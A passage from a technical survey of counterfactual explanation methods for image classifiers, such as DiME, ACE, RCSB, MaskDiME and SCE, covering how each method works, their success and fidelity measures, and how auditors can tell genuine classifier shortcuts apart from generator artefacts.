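To train the network, developers add known noise to real pictures, have the network predict the noise, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error. The trained network can then reverse the noising process step by step. From z_t it computes the average of the slightly cleaner pictures that could have produced z_t, and adding a little fresh noise to this average gives z_{t−1}. Starting from pure noise, a few hundred such steps produce a new, realistic picture. Moderate noise destroys fine detail but leaves the coarse shapes, so starting from a real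 picture with moderate noise produces a variant with the same layout and different details. Most of the counterfactual methods described here depend on this.

A gradient can steer the denoising. Let μ and Σ be the average and the variance that the network computes at a step, and let L be a loss that is small when the picture meets some wish. The next picture then comes from a normal distribution with a shifted centre:

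z_{t−1} ~ N(μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) ∇L, Σ(z_t))

If L is the classifier's error on the target class, each step removes some noise and moves the picture slightly towards that class, while the denoiser moves it towards realistic images.

An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy image is of little use. When Jeanneret and colleagues used that gradient, they flipped only 19.7 per cent of the classifier's decisions.

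### One face from start to finish

The DiME method gives the classifier a clean picture at every step. For example, the input might be a 128 by 128 pixel portrait that a smile classifier labels "not smiling", with "smiling" as the target class.

DiME first adds noise to the portrait up to step 60 of 200. The coarse layout of the face survives, but the exact shape of the mouth does not. For the first step back, DiME uses the untouched portrait as the clean picture and computes the loss

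L = λ_c · (error on "smiling") + λ_p · (perceptual distance from the original)

together with a very small penalty on pixel differences. The perceptual distance compares what another network computes from the two pictures, so it reflects visible content better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The weights are λ_c = 8 and λ_p = 30. Dividing the gradient for the clean picture by √α_t gives an approximate gradient for the noisy one, and with this DiME takes one steered step, from noise level 60 to 59.

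DiME then fully denoises a copy of the new picture without steering. This produces a clean portrait that shows where the process is heading, perhaps with the corners of the mouth a little higher. The classifier evaluates this portrait, and its gradient steers the step from 59 to 58. DiME makes another clean copy from there and continues in this way until no noise is left. If this works, the final picture shows the same person smiling. If the classifier still outputs "not smiling", DiME starts again with λ_c = 10 and, if that fails, with 15, then stops. It succeeded for more than 97 per cent of the faces.

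The clean copies make DiME slow. The step from level 60 takes one run of the denoiser and its copy takes 59 more, for 60 in total. The next step and copy together take 59, and so on. The total is 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs, which agrees with the count of about 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues give. A face that needs all three values of λ_c takes about 5,500 runs.

The denoiser also redraws details that don't affect the decision. It slightly changed the shapes of pendants and hands, for example. In one control experiment, adding noise and removing it without steering flipped 8.6 per cent of the decisions. A few of DiME's successes may therefore be due more to the redrawing than to the classifier's gradient.

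### Making the gradient usable

DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, avoids the long clean copies. If ε̂ is the noise that the network predicts in z_t, rearranging the noising formula gives an estimate of the clean picture in a single jump:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

The classifier evaluates this estimate. For an ordinary classifier, DVCE also needs the help of a robust one, as described earlier. Call the ordinary classifier's gradient v and the robust one's w. If the angle between them is more than 30 degrees, DVCE projects w onto the direction

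u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. A short step along u raises the ordinary classifier's score by 87 per cent of what an equally long step along v would achieve. The sideways part of the step, half as long as the step itself, comes from the robust classifier. DVCE also rescales every step to match the denoiser's own output, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. Earlier guidance methods needed tuning for each picture.

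In one published example, the original image shows a bowl of mashed potato. DVCE keeps the bowl but replaces the potato with guacamole when the target class is "guacamole", and with pasta when it is "carbonara". The classifier being explained is robust, so DVCE needs no borrowed direction. In a comparison of pictures made for that classifier, twenty people found the changes meaningful in 62.0 per cent of DVCE's pictures and 48.4 per cent of those from the direct pixel search of Boreiko and colleagues, though they considered only 34.7 per cent of DVCE's pictures realistic.

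DVCE was also applied to three ordinary networks, with target classes that included churches and stupas (Buddhist monuments). For all three, it mostly changed roofs and towers. This similarity may come from the robust classifier that helped steer all three sets of pictures, so it isn't good evidence that the networks use the same features.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, dispense with the robust classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts the denoiser in front of the classifier. It minimises

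L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where y′ is the target class and F adds a little noise to a picture and removes it again. A faint adversarial pattern doesn't survive F, so it can't lower the loss. The attack has to find changes that the denoiser leaves in place, and people can usually see those. For the CelebA faces, ACE makes 50 attack steps, and each one passes through five denoising steps. The gradient has to travel back through all five, which takes a lot of memory.

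The result still contains unwanted changes, for example to the hair. ACE therefore marks the pixels that have changed most, widens the marked area a little and repaints only that area. At each denoising step of the repainting, it replaces everything outside the area with the original image, with noise added to the same level, so that the finished picture is identical to the original there. The whole procedure takes about 500 runs of the denoiser and is 3.6 times as fast as DiME.

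ACE's images pointed to two classifier errors that Jeanneret and colleagues then confirmed with real photographs. Many of the faces that ACE had changed from "young" to "old" were frowning. When they photographed one person with a relaxed face and then with a frown in the same scene, the classifier's label changed from "young" to "old". High cheekbones and red cheeks kept appearing in the images for the smile classifier. The classifier then labelled a real, unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. Each test used only one person, so the photographs don't show how common these errors are.

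Qiao and colleagues found that when ACE's target class was "old", some women acquired dark patches on their chins. They call this an artefact of the link between beards and age among men, and their own method suppresses it. The method trains a small extra classifier to predict the label from the spurious features alone, and penalises any change that alters this classifier's output. This is wrong for debugging, because if the age classifier does treat a shadow on the chin as a sign of age, a tool that holds spurious features fixed will hide that. In their tests on smiles, a stronger penalty lowered the flip rate, as one would expect if the smile classifier partly relied on the features that the penalty protects.

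### Editing a code instead of the pixels

An autoencoder makes a different kind of search possible. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and its decoder turns such a list back into a picture. A counterfactual example then takes one line:

z′ = z + a · d

Here d is the direction in which the target score rises fastest and a is the distance to move. The decoder turns z′ into the altered picture.

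The bright square example from the first section works like this if we treat its two brightness values as the latent vector. Its score is linear, so d stays the same throughout the search. For a real network, the best direction changes along the way, so the search takes many short steps and recomputes d after each. The gradient has to pass through both the classifier and the decoder.

Ordinary autoencoders lose detail, like the generators described above that work from a short code. A diffusion autoencoder keeps the detail by encoding the picture as a vector, which holds the high-level content, and a noise map, which holds whatever the vector leaves out. A diffusion model that adds no randomness can then rebuild the picture accurately from the two. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, search only over the vector and keep the noise map fixed. MoPaDi, a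 method for microscope images of tissue, is based on the same kind of autoencoder.

Ha and Bender studied networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, instead of a class. They could therefore choose how far to move the prediction, and ask what a face would have to look like for the network to estimate 20 or 80. They also adapted ACE to this task. ACE's edits changed less of the picture, while the latent edits looked better and allowed larger changes of content. Large changes were often necessary, because moving a predicted age by decades takes more than crossing a single decision boundary.

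The noise map tends to hold local variations and fine detail, which a search can't change if it leaves the map fixed. If a small copyright tag were stored there, the search would have to change the decision some other way, and the auditor would never see the tag change.

### Choosing where the change may fall

Even a realistic picture can be hard to interpret if too much has changed. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another songbird. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the picture which changes had affected the label.

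Their method, RCSB, allows changes only inside a region R. It looks for a realistic picture x′ that satisfies

f(x′) = target class, and x′ = x everywhere outside R

where f(x′) now stands for the class that the classifier outputs. The generator is a relative of the diffusion model whose training consisted of filling in missing parts of pictures. Because the surroundings stay clean throughout, the classifier always has some intact context to work with. To choose R automatically, RCSB computes a heatmap, divides the picture into small squares, adds up the heat in each square and keeps the hottest ones, up to about a tenth of the picture. A user can also paint the region by hand or let a segmentation program outline an object.

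In one example with hand-painted regions, the original image is a photograph of a cat and the target class is "tiger". Giving only the paws a tiger's colouring was enough to flip the classifier's decision, and so was changing only the snout. The classifier's label also changed from arctic fox to red fox when either the animal's ears and muzzle or its paws and stomach took on a red fox's features.

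Sobieski and colleagues argue that confining changes to one region makes it certain which change caused the new decision. That is true for the individual picture, but another of their experiments limits what an auditor can infer about how the classifier usually decides. They confined changes to random brush-shaped regions covering 10 to 20 per cent of each picture. These changes still flipped 87.6 per cent of the decisions between zebras and sorrel horses, and about 97 per cent of those between cheetahs and cougars and between two breeds of cat. If changes to nearly any region can flip a decision, a flip shows that the region can affect the classifier, but is little evidence that the classifier normally relies on it. An auditor who suspects a particular region should at least compare it with others of the same size.

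Choosing the region in advance can also hide a fault. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) restricts the change to small regions that seem important and discards the part of the gradient that belongs to the background. This should give tidier pictures of animals, but if the classifier uses the snow behind an animal to recognise it, the snow will stay unchanged. A debugging run should therefore also include counterfactuals in which only the background can change.

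### Working from predictions alone

An auditor testing a supplier's classifier may have access only to its outputs. The diffusion methods described so far also need its gradients, so they can't be used in this case. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, presents a method designed for this situation, called TIME. It uses Stable Diffusion, a large public model that generates images from text.

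TIME teaches this model some new words. Inside the model, every word is a list of numbers, and TIME adjusts only the numbers of the new words. It learns one set of words from all the training images, to capture the general look of the collection. For each class it then learns another set from the images that the classifier assigned to that class. To alter a picture, TIME runs the denoising in reverse with the words for the current class, which yields a noisy version from which the model could rebuild the original. It then denoises this version with the words for the target class. At each step it combines two noise predictions,

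ε = (1 + w) · ε(target class) − w · ε(current class)

so that the picture moves towards the target class and away from the current one. If the decision doesn't flip, TIME tries again with more noise or a larger w.

Learning the words takes hours, while training a new generator takes days, and the experiments ran on a single Nvidia GTX 1080, an old consumer graphics card. The drawback is that the classifier only supplies the labels used to sort the images, so the new words can capture anything the images in a class have in common, including features the classifier doesn't use. In the smiling-faces test bed, the words for "smiling" would probably cover both the smile and the solid tag, regardless of which one the classifier used.

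TIME also changes more of the picture than competing methods do. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for edits to apparent age in larger CelebA portraits. A face-recognition network still recognised 79.3 per cent of people after TIME's edits, compared with 95.0 per cent after DiME's and 99.6 per cent after ACE's.

### Speed and success rates

MaskDiME is a faster version of DiME. It replaces the long clean copies with the single-jump estimate that DVCE uses, so a face needs about 60 runs of the denoiser instead of 1,830. This is consistent with its measured speed, which was more than 30 times that of DiME. MaskDiME was also 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, an earlier attempt to shorten the procedure, and needed about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB. This speed makes it practical to produce counterfactual examples for thousands of images, and an auditor needs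 many examples to find a pattern.

With no other change, single-jump estimates lowered the flip rate on smiles to 55.2 per cent and produced poor pictures. Steering eight times as strongly raised the flip rate to 100 per cent but left visible artefacts. The pictures became convincing only when Guo and colleagues added a mask. At every step, MaskDiME finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (5 per cent of the picture for smiles and 10 per cent for most other tasks) and allows changes only there and in a narrow margin around them.

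The table shows flip rates from their comparison as percentages. The face images are portraits of 256 by 256 pixels, and the animal images are photographs of zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Smiling or not | Zebra or horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | gradients | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DVCE | gradients, plus a robust classifier | not reported | 57.8 |
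| ACE | gradients | 95.0 | 47.0 to 81.0 |
| TIME | predictions only | 97.1 | not reported |
| RCSB | gradients | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| MaskDiME | gradients | 99.4 | 99.7 |

The methods now perform about equally well on faces. They differ more on the animal photographs, but some of those figures come from tests run by competing researchers and may reflect poor settings. Nobody seems to have tuned DiME as carefully for animal photographs as its developers did for the larger portraits, where strengthening the steering raised the share of decisions it flipped from 41 per cent with the default settings to 97 per cent.

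A high flip rate also isn't enough for debugging, because invisible noise can produce one too. Researchers therefore measure how little a method changes, for example by counting the facial attributes that differ between the original and the altered image. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that if a classifier relies on several spurious features, a method that reveals all of them scores worse on this count than one that changes only the mouth. They propose checking instead whether attributes change together in the altered images as much as they occur together in the data. But a classifier may ignore some of the correlations in its training data, and this check would then penalize a method that faithfully leaves those attributes unchanged.

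The preference for small changes matters most for faults that aren't confined to one part of the picture. MaskDiME can't remove a colour cast from a whole slide by changing a tenth of its pixels, and ACE's repainting step keeps edits only in the areas that changed most. To test for such a fault, an auditor should use a method without a mask, such as DiME or a latent edit, although more of the picture will change.

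## Whether a change reflects the classifier or the image generator

A realistic counterfactual example is the joint product of two networks. The classifier determines which way its score has to move, and the generator turns that push into a picture. If a beard or a watermark appears in the picture, an auditor who blames the classifier is reasoning in four steps:

1. The altered image flips the classifier's decision.
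2. The feature that visibly changed caused the flip.
3. The classifier responds to that feature in general, and not just in this image.
4. The classifier therefore relies on the feature.

Running the classifier on the altered image is enough to check the first step, but the next two can't be checked from the image alone. Either can be false even if the image looks entirely convincing.

### How a convincing picture can mislead

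A generator learns which features occur together in its training images, so editing one often changes others. The dark patches that Qiao and colleagues noticed on women's chins may have arisen this way, and the age classifier may have responded only to other signs of age in the same images.

An imperceptible change may also flip the classifier's decision while the visible change has no effect. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to make counterfactual images. When they penalised pixel differences from the original, the decoder learned to return images that looked like the original but contained imperceptible noise that produced the target class. A network that can do this can also add such noise alongside a visible change, such as a new smile.

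The linear classifier from the earlier example has 150,528 pixel values and weights of 0.001 or −0.001, and it gives the original image a score of 1.5. Suppose the generator draws a smile that lowers the score by 0.2. It also shifts every pixel value by about 0.0106 in whichever direction lowers the score, which subtracts another 1.6. The score falls to −0.3 and the decision flips, but a person sees only the smile. Copying only the new mouth into the original gives a score of 1.3, which doesn't flip the decision. Keeping the faint shift but restoring the old mouth gives −0.1, which still does. An auditor can run this cut-and-paste test on real images, although a visible seam may affect the classifier.

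Even if the visible feature did cause the flip, the classifier may respond to it only in this one image. Bender and colleagues note that a classifier's score has small local irregularities among realistic images too, and that a search for the smallest change is likely to find them. A slight tilt of the head might flip the decision for one portrait and have no effect on a thousand others. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases among altered pictures of animals, faces and leaves. The altered images stayed close to real data but did not acquire the features of the target class. Keeping the search on the data manifold therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier responds to the same feature in other images. Applying the same edit to many other photographs tests this more directly.

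### Hair colour or sex?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a woman "blond", and the counterfactual example for "not blond" has darker hair but also looks male. In the CelebA photographs, most of the blond people are women. The classifier may have learned to use sex to predict hair colour, or the generator, which was trained on few photographs of blond men, may have learned to change hair colour and sex together.

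A small calculation shows that the picture alone can't decide between these. Let h be the darkness of the hair and m the maleness of the face, both 0 in the original, and let a positive score mean "blond". One classifier looks only at hair:

f = 5 − 10h

It comes with a generator that raises m by 0.8 whenever it raises h by 1. The decision changes once h reaches 0.5, and by then m has reached 0.4. Another classifier uses both features:

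f = 4.1 − 5h − 4m

The second classifier comes with a generator that can change hair and face independently. The shortest path to the decision boundary changes h and m in proportion to their weights, 5 to 4, and reaches the boundary at h = 0.5 and m = 0.4. The resulting counterfactual example is identical to the first classifier's, but only the second classifier has a fault.

Making the face male while leaving the hair blond (m = 1, h = 0) separates the two classifiers. The hair-only classifier's score stays at 5, while the other's falls from 4.1 to 0.1. The second classifier still answers "blond", so an auditor who recorded only flips would miss the shortcut. Darkening the hair completely while keeping a woman's face is less informative because it flips both classifiers' answers.

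An auditor can also test the generator by comparing two edits. Turning a dark-haired man blond is harder for the generator than darkening a blond woman's hair, because its training data contains few blond men but plenty of dark-haired women. If men turn feminine when they become blond, but women stay women when their hair darkens, the generator is a likely cause. Another test is to run the same generator with a classifier known to ignore sex. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) makes a similar comparison, applying one explanation method to two smile classifiers, one biased on gender and one not. If male features appear as often with the unbiased classifier, they are no evidence against the biased one. If the auditor can find enough real photographs of blond men and dark-haired women, they can test the classifier without using the generator.

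Bender and colleagues' method produced two kinds of "not blond" picture, one with darker hair and one with changes to the features that make a face look male or female. They concluded that the classifier had a shortcut. Separate pictures are better evidence than one that mixes both changes, because hair colour can't explain a flipped prediction if the hair stayed the same.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, made the separation deliberate. The researchers trained a hair classifier on photographs in which sex predicted the label 98 per cent of the time. Their method, DiDAE, turns a photograph into a list of numbers with CLIP, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. It uses labelled photographs to find one direction in this space for blondness and another, at right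 angles to it, for maleness. DiDAE then shifts the photograph's numbers along only one direction, as far as the most extreme value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model renders the result.

In sixteen randomly chosen faces, the edits nearly always changed hair colour or sex as intended, but the classifier's decision flipped only about half the time. The classifier used both features, so when only one was edited, the other still pointed to the original class. A method that changes both at once would flip the decision more reliably but explain the classifier less well.

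Directions in CLIP's space can also be muddled, and the diffusion model may fail to render the intended change. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, Bender, Kunz and colleagues counted a flip only if the real classifier changed its answer on the finished picture and the picture's CLIP measurement showed the intended change. For one direction, an approximate calculation predicted 309 flips, but only 4 passed this check. For the direction representing a fireboat's water jet, 92 of 444 predicted flips passed. The check can't rule out other changes. In their pictures of railway cars, an edit meant to add tracks often rearranged the whole scene.

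### Realism and small changes don't measure fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which a counterfactual example shows what the classifier generally responds to. Papers on image methods have mostly reported how realistic the altered images look and how little they differ from the originals, but neither measures fidelity.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image network called Inception converts a set of real images and a set of altered ones into features, and FID compares the two sets:

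FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values are better. The formula doesn't include the classifier under study, so FID would be the same for a set of altered faces whether or not their new beards had caused the flips.

FID also gives unaltered images a perfect score of zero, because they are being compared with themselves. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a strong bias towards methods that barely change the pixels. A partial remedy is to alter one half of the images, compare them with the untouched other half, then swap the halves and average the scores. This removes the advantage of sharing pixels with the originals, but it still measures only realism. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on classifiers that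 detect faked images, notes that the lowest possible value of such a score is not the best, since it would mean no edit. It compares methods across a range of editing strengths instead of at a single setting.

In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues on handwritten digits, a method called REVISE had the best FID and the smallest pixel changes of all the methods compared, but only 2 per cent of its images reached the target class.

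FID can mislead even when a method flips most decisions. On animal photographs, Zaher and colleagues found that REVISE flipped 98 per cent of decisions, with an FID of 18.5. When they replaced Inception with an adversarially trained network, which is less sensitive to invisible patterns, the FID rose to 50.1. Their own method flipped 95 per cent, and its FID rose only from 8.3 to 9.1. They also measured whether the altered images lay among real images of the target class, with a positive value meaning that they did. REVISE scored −0.48 and their own method 0.74. Their method uses an adversarially trained network to choose its path, so measures based on such networks suit it well, but the comparison still shows that ordinary FID can miss a large difference.

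Distance from the original is no better a guide, because the smallest change can hide a shortcut, as it did for the bright square under pixel distance. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) concludes that every common measure has blind spots and should be reported only alongside others. Bender, Kunz and colleagues go further and report neither realism nor distance. That seems right for ranking debugging methods, since a developer learns more from an ugly image whose background has plainly changed than from a beautiful one that doesn't show why the prediction flipped.

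### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues' 2025 method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), combines four mechanisms. They designed it for fidelity, and they also wanted a person to be able to understand each change and the set of changes to reveal all the features that matter.

A diffusion model keeps the search close to real images, in the same way as in ACE.

SCE smooths out local irregularities. Averaging the classifier's gradient over a neighbourhood of each image would take too long, so SCE trains a second network to imitate the classifier, a process called distillation. The training uses adversarial images, blends of two images and softened labels, all of which discourage abrupt jumps in the second network's score. The search follows the second network's gradient but stops only when the original classifier changes its decision.

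To keep the changes few, SCE penalises the sum of absolute pixel differences and repaints as ACE does. SCE repaints at every step instead of once at the end, so the final repair can't undo the change in the classifier's prediction.

The last mechanism is a lock, which blocks the directions SCE has already used when it searches for another counterfactual example. If a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first picture removed the bow tie, the next one has to change the hat or the background. Bender and colleagues usually got only one or two distinct examples per original before the possibilities ran out. The search is also slow. In the 2026 follow-up, SCE took about 50 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card.

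### Four measures and what they found

Besides the flip rate, Bender and colleagues reported two measures of fidelity. For the non-adversarial rate, they distil the classifier into a new copy that starts from different random weights, and then show the altered images to the copy:

non-adversarial rate = flips that the copy reproduces / all flips

If a classifier really depends on hair colour or a copyright tag, a network trained to imitate it should learn the same dependence, so changing that feature should change both networks' predictions. Noise tailored to the classifier's exact weights should change only the classifier's prediction.

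The dominant rate applies when two known features compete, such as the square and its background:

dominant rate = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the classifier follows the dominant feature, usually the one that covers more pixels, over the other. R_actual is how often that feature changes in the counterfactual examples. If the classifier follows the background in 80 per cent of cases but the background changes in only 40 per cent of the examples, the ratio of R_actual to R_true is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the examples overstate the feature's role.

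The remaining two measures need a separate network that describes images by meaningful features. For CelebA this was a network that scores all 40 facial attributes. Let Δ be the list of differences between the original's scores and the altered image's scores. Then

sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

where the average leaves out the largest entry. If one attribute changes by 0.9 and three others by 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.1 and the sparsity is 0.89. If all four change equally, the sparsity is 0. For two counterfactual examples of the same original,

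diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 0 when both examples change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 when the changes are at right angles.

The table gives results for three classifiers, all built on ResNet-18, a common image network. Each cell shows the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate, both in per cent. The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a collection from several hospitals. For this test, all the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

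| Method | Smiling faces | Smiling faces with a copyright tag | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0 / 98.0 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 56.5 / 29.2 |
| DiME | 100.0 / 91.0 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 93.0 / 44.6 |
| FastDiME | 100.0 / 78.0 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 77.5 / 60.0 |
| SCE | 81.0 / 92.6 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

On the tagged faces, DiME flipped 88.5 per cent of the decisions, but the copy reproduced only 12.4 per cent of those flips. About 11 of every 100 DiME attempts therefore passed both tests, compared with 94 of every 100 for SCE. SCE also scored far higher than DiME on sparsity (72.5 against 4.3 per cent) and diversity (30.9 against 0). The methods were closer on the dominant rate, with 81.7 per cent for SCE, 74.7 for DiME and 86.6 for FastDiME.

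SCE did less well elsewhere. On the tissue images it flipped only 53 per cent of the decisions, leaving an auditor with no explanation for the rest. Counting only attempts that pass both tests, it led FastDiME there by just 53 per cent to about 47. On ordinary smiling faces it came last by that count, with 75 per cent against 97 for ACE. When the classifier for the tagged faces was a vision transformer instead of ResNet-18, SCE's flip rate fell to 66.5 per cent. Its non-adversarial rate fell to 63.9 per cent but was still the highest of the four methods.

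Bender and colleagues also removed each mechanism in turn on the Square images, where the full method flipped every decision and had a non-adversarial rate of 96.1 per cent. Without smoothing, it flipped only 2 per cent. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5 per cent, and the copy reproduced 41.4 per cent of those. Removing the sparsity mechanism left the flip rate at 100 per cent but cut the dominant rate from 103.9 to 25.8, so most examples no longer mainly changed the background, which the classifier relied on most. Without the lock, diversity fell from 95.5 to 7.4 per cent. Each part seems to matter on these simple images, but the experiment can't show that the same holds for photographs.

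### What a second copy can't detect

The same researchers devised both SCE and the measures on which it does best. The non-adversarial rate in particular favours SCE, because SCE uses one distilled copy of the classifier to search for changes, and the measure tests those changes on another distilled copy. A change that works on one smooth copy of the classifier is likely to work on a second, whatever the change looks like.

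The 2026 follow-up acknowledges a related weakness. Some meaningless patterns fool every network trained on the same data, so they pass the test. Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that SCE often changed the hair classifier's decision by painting masks and textures on faces that no longer looked real, yet SCE still scored 96.5 per cent on the non-adversarial rate. The earlier paper had shown SCE weakening a smile with heavy make-up and with a black outline around the face, and had presented these as two strategies of the classifier. They may instead be meaningless patterns that transfer between networks.

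The test can also reject a correct finding as adversarial. This happens when the classifier in use has a fault that depends on its exact weights, such as a strong response to one hospital's label, and the copy doesn't have that fault. A flip that the copy reproduces is less likely to be adversarial, but one that it doesn't reproduce still needs checking if the change is clearly visible.

SCE scored lower on the tissue images in a later run of the benchmark, which used a somewhat different protocol. Its non-adversarial rate was 78.9 per cent, compared with 100 per cent before, and its diversity was 0, compared with 33.6 per cent. Bender, Kunz and colleagues also replaced the dominant rate with a score that penalises overstating a feature as much as understating it. If r is the old ratio, the new score is exp(−|ln r|), which is 0.5 both for r = 0.5 and for r = 2. They now give most weight to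 whether retraining on the counterfactual examples improves the classifier.

The new benchmark is biased towards DiDAE, which comes from the same group. On CelebA, the network that measures sparsity and diversity was trained on the same labels that define DiDAE's directions, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their method. They show every attempt by every method on sixteen random faces, including the failures, which guards against cherry-picked examples better than any of the scores. They list a blinded study of unfiltered pictures with human judges as future work.

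### Using the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to reduce the generator's influence by choosing the destination inside the classifier. An image network first computes a list of features z, and its last layer turns them into class scores with a linear formula. Between two classes, the decision boundary in feature space is therefore flat, like a mirror. If w·z + b is the difference between the two class scores, the method, called Mirror-CFE, moves the features along

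z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) · w / ‖w‖²

With k = 0.5, the features lie on the boundary. This is the earlier DeepFool step, applied to features instead of pixels. With k = 1, the features are reflected across the boundary, which swaps the confidences for the two classes. Intermediate values give a gradual transition from one class to the other.

The classifier alone determines this path. But people can't view features directly, so Mirror-CFE still has to train a decoder to turn them into pictures, and this is the decoder that hid noise. Chowdhury and colleagues countered this with an extra training term. If the new features are twice as far from the original's features as from those of a real image of the target class, the term trains the decoder to produce a picture roughly twice as far from the original picture as from that real image. A decoder that only adds noise to the original violates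 this proportion.

They also fed the finished pictures back to the classifier. On digits, clothing and blood cells, its confidence differed from the intended value by less than three percentage points on average. This shows that the decoder can make pictures that bring the classifier close to the intended confidence, but noise hidden in a picture could have the same effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues test for hidden noise by blurring the images slightly, which should destroy a faint pattern but leave a real change intact. On the digits, the GAN-based method ExpGAN reached the target class in every case before blurring and in 61 per cent afterwards, while Mirror-CFE went from 100 to 99 per cent. The test is easy to run but misses some adversarial changes. Chowdhury and colleagues judged by eye that Mirror-CFE's first flips were still adversarial for blood cells and for most of their clothing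 examples, yet 99 per cent of the first flips on those datasets kept the target class after blurring, as did 99 per cent of the blood-cell images made by a plain adversarial attack.

### Doing without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use no image generator in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They object that other methods explain one black box with another, and they build each change from pixel values that already matter to the classifier.

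The method starts with images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each one, a program called ReX masks parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the output "diseased" when everything else is masked. A stricter version also requires that masking those pixels alone would change the output. Kelly and colleagues store these sets in a database.

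For an image that the classifier labels healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and retrieves its stored set of pixel values. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image, either at the position of the abnormality in the diseased one or wherever a clinician chooses. Every pixel inside the rectangle moves a step towards the nearest stored value, and the classifier is run again on the result. If the label doesn't change, the pixels move further, and if that fails, the rectangle grows. A final step softens the rectangle's edges. The method is deterministic and requires no training.

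Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. They counted an attempt as a success only if the classifier's decision flipped and the image stayed within a set distance of the original. With the stricter pixel sets, the method succeeded for 85 per cent of the brain scans at a perceptual distance of 0.25, and for 67 per cent of the skin pictures at 0.48. At those distances it did better than a GAN and a diffusion method. When they allowed larger changes to the skin pictures, the generators succeeded more often.

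One comparison supports Kelly and colleagues' complaint about generators. The GAN's altered images resembled each other much more than the originals did, as if the GAN had learned one transformation and applied it to everyone. An auditor who saw the same change in every picture might attribute it to a shortcut in the classifier. Kelly and colleagues mostly blame the GAN for the similarity, but add that shortcuts in the classifier may have increased it.

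The drawback is that the altered scan may not look like one from a possible patient. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need it to. If a small patch that no doctor would call a tumour makes the classifier output "tumour", they want to find it. But the patch may produce an input unlike any real scan, which brings back the difficulty with adversarial examples. Their criterion for success can't rule this out, since invisible noise that flips the decision while barely changing the image would satisfy it. The method also keeps only the list of brightness or colour values from the diseased image and discards their arrangement, so it is poorly suited to a classifier that responds to the shape of a lesion. And it can only use values that occur in its collection of diseased images.

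*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) removes the classifier instead. Its generator learns which features healthy and diseased images share and which are specific to each group, then swaps only the specific ones. This is intended to avoid the classifier's biases, so the resulting images can't reveal them. An auditor could still use the method as a control. If all the malignant samples come from one hospital, the generator will probably change that hospital's stain along with the cells, even though no classifier is involved. A stain change in an ordinary counterfactual example is then evidence against the classifier only if it is larger than the change in the control, or if changing the stain alone changes the classifier's score.

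## From single examples to a named fault

If a watermark fades in one counterfactual example, the classifier may have relied on the watermark in that image. This is still a hypothesis about a single image, even after an auditor has ruled out hidden noise and side effects of the generator. To repair the classifier, its developer needs to know which feature it wrongly relies on, in how many images, and how strongly.

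### From a contrast to a finding

Getting from one contrast between an original and its altered copy to a finding of that kind takes roughly six steps:

1. Make counterfactual examples for many originals.
2. Describe what changed in each pair and group similar changes.
3. Name the feature behind a suspicious group, precisely enough that somebody else could add or remove it.
4. Change only that feature in fresh images.
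5. Record how often the label changes and how far the score moves.
6. Make a comparable change to a control feature and compare the effects.

Describing and naming take the most human work, and in medical audits experts have annotated thousands of contrasts. The test needs new images because the search finds a feature only in images where changing it worked, and testing on those same images would exaggerate the effect. Recording the score reveals features that matter but don't decide the label alone, such as sex for the hair classifier. The test also needs a control because almost any edit can change the score, as the experiment with random regions showed.

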